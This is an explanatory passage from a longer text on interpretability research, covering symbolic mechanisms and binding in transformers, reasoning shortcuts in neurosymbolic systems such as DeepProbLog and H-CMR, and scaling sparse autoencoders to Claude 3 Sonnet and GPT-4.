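In a symbol abstraction head, the queries and keys represent tokens, so the second "iac" in a group matches the first. The values represent only an item's place in its group. If the value is (1, 0) for the first item and (0, 1) for the second, and the head gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its output is (0.9, 0.1). The group "ptest yi ptest" produces the same output, although it shares no token with the first group, and "yi ptest ptest" produces (0.1, 0.9). The output therefore shows which variable the third item fills, but not its token.

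An ordinary induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. A symbolic induction head similarly predicts the next variable, in this case A. The retrieval head then uses A as a pointer to find the item that fills A in the last group, "ks", and copies it.

The causal evidence comes from pairs of prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules:

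| Rule | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks |

Each complete group ends in the same token in both prompts. Yang and colleagues copied activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. An activation that represented only the token should change nothing. One that represented the variable should make the model answer "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both of the original prompts. They scored each head by how far it moved the model towards that answer:

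s = [f′(ixe) − f′(ks)] − [f(ixe) − f(ks)]

Here f is the score the model gives a token before the copying, and f′ is the score afterwards. If "ixe" trails "ks" by 3 points before and leads by 2 afterwards, s is 5. The test for retrieval heads used two ABA prompts ending in "ks ixe" and "ixe ks", so that the token changed but the variable didn't. The effects appeared in the layers and positions that the three-stage account predicts.

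The attention patterns also fitted the account, and were sharper in the second group than in the first. Symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads produced the most similar outputs when the variable was the same, whereas retrieval heads did so when the token was the same. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling random heads, or low-scoring heads in the same layers, had that effect only when almost no heads were left.

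The model does not fully separate variables from tokens, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head also retain some information about the token. However, a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was over 98 per cent accurate with a completely different set, so part of each output represents the variable in the same way whichever token fills it. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements the three stages only approximately.

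They repeated the causal tests on 12 more models. Given ten complete groups as examples, all nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were almost perfectly accurate and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, which are older, did poorly and lacked robust symbol abstraction heads. Al-Saeedi and Härmä report in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) that even a two-layer model can learn abstract templates when its training data consist of them.

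The three stages also appeared in letter-string analogies and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The same heads were often important for both ABA patterns and letter strings, but verbal analogies depended on other heads, and even the synonym and antonym analogies shared few heads with each other. Models may therefore use the same strategy in many tasks without having a single component that carries it out.

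### Attaching a variable to a token

A retrieval head can find "ks" only if the network has recorded that "ks" fills A. This is the binding problem again. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short passages, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract tag, which they call a binding ID. It does this by adding a vector to each:

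name e in pair k: f(e) + b(k)

country a in pair k: g(a) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) depend only on the pair. To find where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's. Because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, addition is enough here, unlike in a tensor product.

If this account is right, swapping the tags on "France" and "Thailand" should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags from 500 samples, added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still gave the original answer.

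| Change | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors of the same size | at least 97% | 100% |

Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as the account predicts. The tags also transferred between tasks. With three pairs, accuracy on the capital-city task was 88 per cent with its own tags, 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47 per cent with tags from a task with longer attributes. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The exchanges worked better in larger models, but on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

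The tags are continuous. Mixtures of tags can also serve as tags, and the model confuses two tags that are too close together. Variable names in a program only have to differ, but these tags also have to be far enough apart.

Two or three pairs are also a very short list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving a bound item. They separated them with pairs of prompts such as these:

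| Prompt | List | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the vector at the end of the second prompt into the original prompt. Under the positional mechanism, the vector represents a position, "the second pair", and the model should answer "jam". Under the lexical mechanism, it represents the word in the question, "Ann", and the model should answer "ale". Under what they call the reflexive mechanism, it points directly to "pie", and the model should answer "pie".

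With 20 groups, position determined the answer almost completely at the start and end of the list, but only about 20 per cent of the time in the middle. There the positional signal spread over neighbouring groups, and the other two mechanisms contributed more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a score for each group i:

Yᵢ = w₁N(i; p, σ²) + w₂[i = l] + w₃[i = r]

The first term is a bell curve centred on the position p, and it is wider for groups in the middle. Each bracket is 1 for the group that the lexical or reflexive mechanism selects and 0 for every other group. This formula scored 0.95 for how closely it matched the output probabilities of Gemma-2 2B, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

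A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the answer "pie", so the researchers tested the reflexive mechanism further. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. Copying the vector just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector must have pointed to a word, as a variable in a program does, instead of containing it.

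But this system becomes less reliable with distance, unlike a program's variables. When the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### How training data produce a symbolic solution

All these models were already trained, so the experiments don't show why they developed such mechanisms. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on prompts with one complete group and one incomplete group, such as "iac ilege iac ks ixe". Their main network, which had the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small, developed three symbol abstraction heads in its first layer. These heads had the attention patterns and similarities that Yang and colleagues had described.

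To measure how far a network relies on abstract roles, they swapped the role of the third item. They averaged its activation over 1,000 ABA prompts to get e_A and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get e_B, using the same tokens in both sets. To turn an A into a B, they changed the item's activation z at every layer ℓ simultaneously:

z(ℓ) ← z(ℓ) − e_A(ℓ) + e_B(ℓ)

Suppose that at one layer e_A is (1, 0, 0.2), e_B is (0, 1, 0.2) and z is (1, 0.1, 0.7). The new activation is (0, 1.1, 0.7). The edit changes the first two numbers, which represent the role, and leaves the third, which depends on the token, the same. The flip rate is the share of new prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. Because the same two averages are used for every prompt, a high flip rate means that the network represents the role in much the same way for all tokens.

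Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways and measured the flip rate when each network first reached 95 per cent accuracy:

| What varied | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Share of tokens that appear in only one role | Near 0% when all do | 98% when none do |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
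| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The first comparison is the least informative because networks trained on very few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so they had no working rule to swap.

The second comparison avoids this problem, since every network was almost perfect on new prompts of the kind it had trained on. If half the tokens appear only as A and the other half only as B, a network can learn each token's type and complete the last group with the token of the same type as the third item, without comparing tokens. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the types after training. Networks trained on fully separated types failed with a vocabulary of 100 but succeeded with much larger vocabularies, so other kinds of diversity can prevent the shortcut.

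The two rules were the three-item patterns ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-item patterns such as ABABA and AABBA. Some of the rise from 5 to 95 per cent may therefore come from the longer patterns rather than from the larger number of rules.

With a vocabulary of only 50 or 100 tokens, networks first learned a solution that worked on new prompts but had a low flip rate. The flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. With 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching high accuracy. Li and Webb compare the delay to "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples begins to generalise much later. They describe the early solution as statistical. A small vocabulary makes such a solution easier, since the training set contained two million of the roughly 11 million prompts possible with 50 tokens, compared with about 20,000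 trillion possible with 10,000 tokens.

A much smaller, two-layer network skipped the statistical phase. Its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it first reached high accuracy, although it needed more training steps than the large network. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for a statistical solution. During its statistical phase, the large network would have looked just as competent in an ordinary test, so accuracy alone can't show which kind of solution a network uses.

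The flip rate tests for only one form of representation at one position. A network that had learned the rule would still have a low flip rate if it recorded the rule elsewhere or if its role vectors varied with the token.

### Rotation instead of retrieval

The networks that Li and Webb trained had neither symbolic induction heads nor retrieval heads. They seem to apply the rule through a rotation at the last position. The networks hold the two query tokens in separate parts of the vector, one for A and one for B, and later layers read the answer from only one part.

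Suppose the vector's first number represents the A token, its second represents the B token, and the output depends only on the second. Under ABB, the network leaves the vector unchanged and outputs the B token. Under ABA, it rotates the vector by 90 degrees, which puts the A token's number in second place. The operation does not depend on what the tokens are, much like the calculation that swapped colours in a tensor product.

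Li and Webb trained simple classifiers on ABA prompts to predict whether the first query token was the right answer, then tested them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. In layers 0 to 4, the classifiers' predictions always matched the token's role, so they were wrong under the new rule. The predictions changed gradually over the next layers, and from layer 7 onwards they always matched the right answer. This shows that the network converts roles into answers in its middle layers. The evidence for a rotation is weaker because it comes from a simplified plot in which the activations follow a curved path through the layers.

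Li and Webb suspect that the other two kinds of head require more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their task also had only one complete group, so there was no sequence of earlier groups to combine.

### The same signatures without attention

A transformer has two features that might favour symbolic solutions. Its queries and keys compare tokens directly, and its separate values allow a pointer to differ from what it points to. Li and Webb tested whether these features were necessary by altering transformers with a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate was still 100 per cent when the same vectors served as queries, keys and values, and when each position had its own feed-forward weights. It was about 90 per cent when a small network replaced the direct comparison.

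They then trained a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention. It is a plain stack of layers, each computing weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passing them through a simple function. It also had a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five training runs, and tying tokens to one role lowered the rate, as in the transformer. It took about 40,000 steps to become fully accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. How it computes the answer is still unknown. Like NETtalk, it has a separate block of inputs for each position, so it can't handle prompts longer than it was designed for, and its success doesn't show that perceptrons could replace transformers on ordinary text.

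Binding showed a similar pattern. In prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", swapping the binding ID at the final name made both kinds of network give the other person's attribute every time. The swap worked only 23 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of five, and 44 per cent of the time when each token was always a name or always an attribute. Words in ordinary language also mostly keep to one of these roles, since "Alice" is rarely an attribute, yet Feng and Steinhardt's swaps almost always worked. Large models train on far more varied text, so results from the small task may not carry over directly.

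These experiments also bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that nothing forces a network to be systematic. The 12-layer transformer supports this objection, because the same design became systematic with some training data and relied on particular tokens with other data. But with sufficiently varied data, transformers of several designs and a perceptron all developed the same signature. At least on these tasks, systematicity follows predictably from the data, although the design doesn't guarantee it.

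### Are these vectors symbols?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say that the researchers have found only vectors that stay the same across inputs in a few narrow tasks, not symbols. Yang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that networks can reason abstractly without built-in symbols, but only by developing symbol processing of their own. The four properties of a representation that is both symbolic and sub-symbolic help show where the two views differ.

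The content of these vectors is learned, but there is little of it. In the ABA task, A means little more than "the same as the first item", a role that other concepts can fill. Harnad wanted symbols whose meaning came from experience of things such as horses and stripes, and the vector for A encodes nothing about such things.

Their reusable identity is good within a task, where the classifier was 98 per cent accurate on new tokens. Binding IDs can also transfer between tasks, but unevenly. Some information about the token remains, and verbal analogies use different attention heads. Smolensky expected networks to follow rules approximately, and the leftover information fits his view better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. Yang and colleagues point out that people also reason better about some subjects than others, so approximate rule-following may not distinguish networks from people, though it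 still matters to anyone who wants to rely on a rule for every case.

The role swap shows that researchers can change a role without changing the token that fills it. But they need to know the role in advance and average over many matched prompts to find its vector. The change also lasts for only one prompt, whereas the previous methods attempted lasting edits.

The property with the best evidence is use by general rules, since the models apply the pattern to arbitrary tokens. But with only two rules, "this item is a B" and "the rule is ABB" are true of exactly the same prompts. So the vector e_B might represent the whole rule, and the swap might switch the model between two procedures. This interpretation fits one of the comparisons in Llama-3.1 70B, where symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the correlation was 0.86). Function vectors represent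 the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Yang and colleagues instead take the overlap to mean that function vectors can carry out symbolic computation.

Researchers could decide between these views by testing whether the parts recombine. If a network has separate representations of A and B, they should be able to use these to make it follow a pattern that it has neither trained on nor seen in the prompt, such as ABBA. A network that only switches between known rules could not do this. Li and Webb's experiment with ten rules comes closer to this test, but its swap was between ABABA and ABABB, which differ only in the last item and were both in the training data.

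Symbolic inference also normally uses one conclusion as a premise for the next, as an external rule engine does. The swap from spider to ant showed a model using an intermediate result, but in the second step the model retrieved a stored fact about ants. In the ABA and binding tasks, models apply a rule to unfamiliar items, but they need to draw only one conclusion.

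## Logic programs that run on learned concepts

An external rule engine needs discrete symbols as input, and a photograph doesn't contain any. Neurosymbolic systems use a neural network to turn the raw input into probabilities over concepts, then apply explicit rules to derive the answer from those concepts. Concept bottleneck models have the same two stages but usually learn the second from data, whereas in neurosymbolic systems a person writes the rules.

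Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built such a system on a probabilistic version of Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. Their rule for adding two handwritten digits is

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2

This rule means that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is the sum of X2 and Y2. The logic program can't process images, so a neural network implements "digit" by giving each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The program handles these probabilities like any others.

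### Learning digits from their sums

The training examples contain pairs of images and their sums, but no labels for the individual digits. Suppose the images show a 2 and a 3, so the label is 5, and the half-trained network gives these probabilities:

| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.3 |

If p and q are the probabilities for the first and second image, the probability of a sum s is

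P(s) = Σᵢ p(i) q(s − i)

Two pairs of digits in the table make 5. Reading the images as 2 and 3 contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and reading them as 3 and 2 contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so P(5) is 0.36. Training minimises the loss L = −ln P(5), which is now 1.02. For any weight θ in the network, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂P × Σᵢ (∂P/∂p(i) × ∂p(i)/∂θ)

The logic program supplies ∂P/∂p(i), which is q(5 − i). This is 0.5 for the digit 2, 0.2 for 3 and 0 for 7. Everything after that is ordinary neural network training. The network computes a raw score for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The pressure on each raw score then equals the digit's share of P(5) minus its current probability:

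| Digit in the first image | Current probability | Share of P(5) | Pressure on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.83 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The effect is the same as if someone had labelled the first image "83 per cent 2, 17 per cent 3". This label comes from the rule and the network's own guess about the other image, so a bad early guess can reinforce itself. Sums that only one pair of digits can produce, such as 0 (0 + 0) and 18 (9 + 9), help prevent this.

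*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares this method with an ordinary network that predicts the sum directly from the two images. The table shows accuracy on new pairs from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

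DeepProbLog needs less data because it only has to learn to recognise ten digits, whereas the ordinary network has to learn a hundred combinations of digits. With 300 training pairs, DeepProbLog's results were erratic, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

The learned digits also worked in a program for adding two-digit numbers, where the same network scored 93.4 per cent without further training. That is close to the 94.5 per cent predicted from its 97.2 per cent accuracy on single-digit sums, since adding two-digit numbers involves twice as many images (0.972² = 0.945). Changing the rules can also compensate for bad data. After the researchers replaced 80 per cent of the training labels with random sums, the original program scored 46.4 per cent. A program with an added rule for random labels scored 73.2 per cent and correctly estimated how many labels were random.

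Longer numbers make the sum of products slow to compute. Two four-digit numbers have 100 million possible joint readings. *DeepProofLog* (2025) adds the numbers one position at a time and passes the probability of a carry to the next position. Each position then has 100 pairs of digits and at most two possible carries, so there are no more than 800 cases in total.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

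A training set might include the digits 2, 3 and 4 in only two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets both answers right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Its training loss is as low as if it read every digit correctly. But given a 3 and a 4, it reads them as 2 and 3 and answers 5 instead of 7.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review such cases, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts. If r(2) is the digit that the network reads when it sees a 2, the training data require only that

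r(2) + r(3) = 5 and r(2) + r(4) = 6

There are three unknowns and two equations. The network can read 2 as anything from 0 to 5 and adjust the other two digits to fit, which gives six solutions, five of them shortcuts. In general, let α map the true concepts to the ones the network reads, and let β stand for the rules. A shortcut is any α that changes at least one concept but satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g)

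for every combination of true concepts g in the training data.

Adding the example 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data would force the network to read 2 correctly, and the original examples would then force it to read 3 and 4 correctly. For the same reason, the full addition task has no shortcuts as long as one network reads each image separately. Two images of a digit d add up to 2d, and the network reads both the same way, so it must read each as d.

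Other rules allow shortcuts no matter how much data there is. For example, a self-driving car might have the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should, so more examples of when to stop or go cannot reveal the mistake. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one, in which concepts can be swapped without violating any constraint.

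The number of shortcuts also depends on the network's design. Marconato and colleagues consider a task with two binary digits, labelled by whether they differ. If the network reads both digits together, 16 of the 256 possible mappings always give the right label, and 15 of these are shortcuts. If it applies the same mapping to each digit separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1.

### How common shortcuts are, and what removes them

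Nobody has a good estimate of how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Marconato and colleagues report that they appear regularly in benchmarks under standard training. Shortcuts can severely impair concept identification. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports DeepProbLog's F1 scores for identifying concepts, which penalise both missed concepts and false alarms. The scores were 4 per cent on MNIST-EvenOdd, a variant of digit addition, and 25 per cent on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of shapes.

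*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* gives an early example of a network satisfying a rule without learning the right concepts. The network trained on sets of three images in which the third digit was the sum of the other two. It soon read every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. The paper then added a term to the training objective that rewards using all the digits about equally often. With a weight of 2 the network still read every image as 0, with 4 it sometimes learned the right digits, and with 8 it always did. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this trivial way of satisfying a rule from shortcuts in which the network learns a different but consistent set of meanings.

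The table applies several remedies from the review to the example with 2 + 3 and 2 + 4.

| Remedy | Effect on the five shortcuts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label one image of a 2 | Removes all five if the network recognises other 2s from it | Someone has to label concepts |
| Give the products, 6 and 8, as well as the sums | Removes all five | Needs a suitable second task and its labels |
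| Require the network to redraw each image from its concepts | Removes only the one that reads 2 and 4 as the same digit | Hard to do with real photographs |
| Reward using all the digits equally | No guarantee | Doesn't tie any digit to its meaning |

Adding products removes every shortcut here because 2 appears in both pairs. It does not remove every shortcut when the training pairs are 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, although Marconato and colleagues claim it does. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both sums and both products right.

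The most striking recent improvement comes from *Right for the Right Reasons*, which uses a few labelled examples as prototypes. The network represents each image as a vector and assigns it to the concept whose labelled examples are nearest. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score rose from 4 to 96 per cent on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 per cent on Kand-Logic. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is easier with digits than with street scenes. In the review's comparison, four remedies had been tried on BDD-OIA, a driving task with real dashcam images. They included prototypes and full concept labels, and none removed all the shortcuts.

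Developers can also look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss estimates how many a task allows, and another procedure checks whether any exist. Without concept labels, a developer can train several networks and compare their readings. Disagreement between equally accurate networks reveals an ambiguity, but agreement doesn't prove the readings are right, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

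### Concepts derived by learned rules

In DeepProbLog's addition program, a person writes the rule and the network predicts every digit. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), which learns its rules and also uses them to derive most of its concepts. A neural network predicts a few source concepts from the input, along with a vector of additional information. A memory stores several learned rules for each of the other concepts. For each input, a second network, the selector, chooses among these rules, and the system applies the chosen rules by ordinary logic.

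For example, the memory might contain these rules:

Danger ← Pedestrian ∧ OnRoad

Danger ← Fog

Brake ← Danger

The probability of a concept is the total weight that the selector gives to the rules that hold:

p(C) = Σₖ wₖ lₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of rule k, and lₖ is 1 if the rule's conditions hold and 0 if they don't. If there is a pedestrian on the road and no fog, and the selector gives the two danger rules weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of danger is 0.9. The system treats any concept with a probability above 0.5 as true, so it also infers that it should brake. A learned ordering of the concepts prevents circular definitions, such as braking depending on danger and danger depending on braking.

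If the pedestrian is actually on the pavement and a person corrects OnRoad to false, neither danger rule applies any longer, so Danger and Brake both become false. By contrast, setting "Rome" to true in an ordinary concept bottleneck left "Paris" true.

Debot and colleagues tested H-CMR on bird photographs, digit addition, CIFAR10 (a set of everyday images), and artificial data with strongly related concepts. It predicted concepts about as accurately as an ordinary neural network and two other models that link related concepts. Correcting some of H-CMR's concepts by hand improved its remaining predictions far more than it did for a model that predicts each concept independently, and at least as much as it did for the two models that link concepts.

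People can also write rules into H-CMR's memory during training. On digit addition, the supplied rules defined 18 concepts in terms of ten others. H-CMR stayed accurate even when most concept labels were missing, because errors on the derived concepts could train the source concepts through the rules. DeepProbLog learns digits in the same way, so this indirect training could also allow shortcuts where labels are scarce. In the main experiments, H-CMR had labels for all its concepts. The CIFAR10 labels came from a model that matches images with text, so they may have contained mistakes.

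The rules are readable, but they don't always explain the decision. Opaque networks still predict the source concepts and select the rule. Suppose the memory contains both "C ← A" and "C ← not A". Whatever the value of A, one rule makes C true and the other makes it false, so the selector can determine C by choosing between them. Debot and colleagues prove that H-CMR can match any neural classifier with any set of concepts, provided it has at least two rules for each concept and task. They count this as a strength. On digit addition, H-CMR kept a high accuracy even with few concepts, so much of the information must have reached the answer through the extra vector and the selector, where someone reading only the chosen rule would not see it.

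### Running a rule on a language model's hidden state

Both of those systems include concepts by design. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, instead extract them from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that other developers had already trained. They use Plate's holographic vectors to encode a question such as "What is 842 mod 910?", which asks for the remainder after dividing 842 by 910:

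n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + type ⊛ modulo

Here n₁ and n₂ mark the first and second number. The model processes the question as usual up to layer 17 of 32. A learned linear encoder converts the activation at the last token into a vector of this form, and unbinding recovers the digits and the type of problem. An ordinary Python function calculates the answer, which the system encodes as another holographic vector. A learned decoder turns that vector into an activation, and the model continues from the average of this activation and the original one. The decoder needed further training on the model's final answers, because the later layers normally receive an activation that represents the question, not its solution.

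The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this system, the unaided model, the same model prompted to work step by step, and a version fine-tuned with LoRA. For multiplication and the lowest common multiple, only the last three digits of the answer count.

| Problem | With the rule | Unaided | Step by step | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.0 | 57.0 | 74.0 | 18.3 |
| Multiplication | 97.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |
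| Greatest common divisor | 94.4 | 62.8 | 94.0 | 89.8 |
| Lowest common multiple | 88.2 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Square, then modulo | 65.3 | 3.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
| Addition (not in training) | 99.7 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 1.0 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 98.1 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 51.0 |

These gains measure how well the system reads the question from an activation and writes the answer back, not how well the model does arithmetic, because the Python function did the calculation. The encoder misread the hundreds, tens and ones digits 1.5, 2.0 and 1.0 per cent of the time, respectively. If these errors were independent, it would read all six digits of a question correctly about 91 per cent of the time. The result for squares is much lower, perhaps because a single decoder can't easily override the model's own computation on a difficult problem. LoRA is a weak comparison because it made the model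 worse at modulo problems, even though the training data included them.

The system intervenes only if the problem type it detects matches a known type with a score of at least 0.8. In one example, a modulo question scored 1.03 and an integer division question scored 0.57. The small losses on addition and integer division suggest that the system still occasionally intervened when it should not have.

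The experiment is interesting mainly because it shows that an exact rule can work on a vector the model learned. A calculator could do the same arithmetic from the text of the question, without any encoding errors. A harder test would apply a rule to something the model inferred that isn't stated in the prompt.

### What the rules guarantee

Rules can guarantee that an answer follows from the predicted concepts if the system applies them whenever it makes a prediction. DeepProbLog does this, and gives zero probability to any answer that contradicts the rules. The Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty during training. The finished network predicts without them, so it can break them on new inputs.

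Neither method guarantees that the concepts mean what their names suggest. The network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still follows the stopping rule perfectly. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving it to an ambulance, which may go through a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians in the road. The new rule is correct, but the ambulance would drive at pedestrians because the network would classify them as red lights. Even before the move, the system's explanation for stopping would be false whenever it reported a red light where there was only a pedestrian.

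Formal proofs have the same limitation. Because H-CMR's rules are explicit, software can prove that the model never predicts both black wings and white wings for the same bird. This guarantee is useful, but the model can still be wrong about the color of the bird's wings.

Systems that use a language model as the first stage have a similar weakness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one called Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a separate solver derives the answer. If the solver can't process the translation, its error message goes back to the language model, which tries again. This catches badly formed expressions but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning. If the model translates "every guest paid" as "some guest paid", the solver accepts the expression and makes valid deductions from a false premise.

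Testing the concepts against labelled examples is therefore as important as checking the rules. A proof that a task has no shortcuts gives further assurance, but only for a network that fits its training data perfectly. If that network later misreads a badly written 7 as a 1, the program will return the wrong sum even though its addition rules are correct.

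## Whether interpretability survives scaling: the measurements

A program that adds handwritten digits needs ten concepts, and the bird classifiers used 112. A large language model may represent millions, and nobody has a list of them. Scaling could make models harder to interpret in three ways. A method that finds readable concepts in a small model might find none in a large one. It might find so many that neither people nor machines can check what they mean. Or developers might have to make a large model less capable to keep it readable. These problems are separate, so a method could find readable concepts in a model of any size and still leave too many to check.

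### Sparse autoencoders on production models

Until 2024, researchers mostly used sparse autoencoders on small language models. In May of that year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The next month, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4.

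| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest dictionary | 34 million features | 16 million features |
| Layer studied | Halfway through the model | Five-sixths of the way through |
| Dead features in the largest dictionary | 65% | 7% |
| Quality of the reconstruction | At least 65% of the variance | Predictions as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

A feature is dead if it did not activate once in 10 million tokens. In Templeton and colleagues' smaller dictionaries, 2 per cent of the one million features and 35 per cent of the four million were dead. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many working features, roughly 12 million against 2.7 million. Gao and colleagues prevented most dead features by choosing better starting weights and by training dead features to reconstruct what the active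 ones had missed. Without these measures, up to 90 per cent of their features died.

Some of the working features were abstract. One feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a misspelled word in ordinary English. When the researchers forced it to three times its maximum strength on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they made it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another one. When the researchers forced it on while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3.

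These examples show that sparse autoencoders work on large models, at least for some concepts. The worry in 2023 was that they would not work on such models at all.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Estimates of how much an autoencoder misses depend on the measure used. An older measure compares the damage to a model's predictions from using the autoencoder's reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2 per cent on this measure, but zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss. With the reconstruction in place of the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

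Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but not to zero. For a dictionary of n features with k of them active at a time, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to their GPT-4 results:

E = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

E is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n, so it is a floor that no dictionary can get below. With 32 active features, the formula gives:

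| Features in the dictionary | Error that a larger dictionary could remove | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 256 million (extrapolated) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Allowing 128 active features lowers the floor only to about 0.18. Gao and colleagues also found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, and the compute per token grows with n. Using sixteen times as many features to reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.26 would therefore take about six times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much compute.

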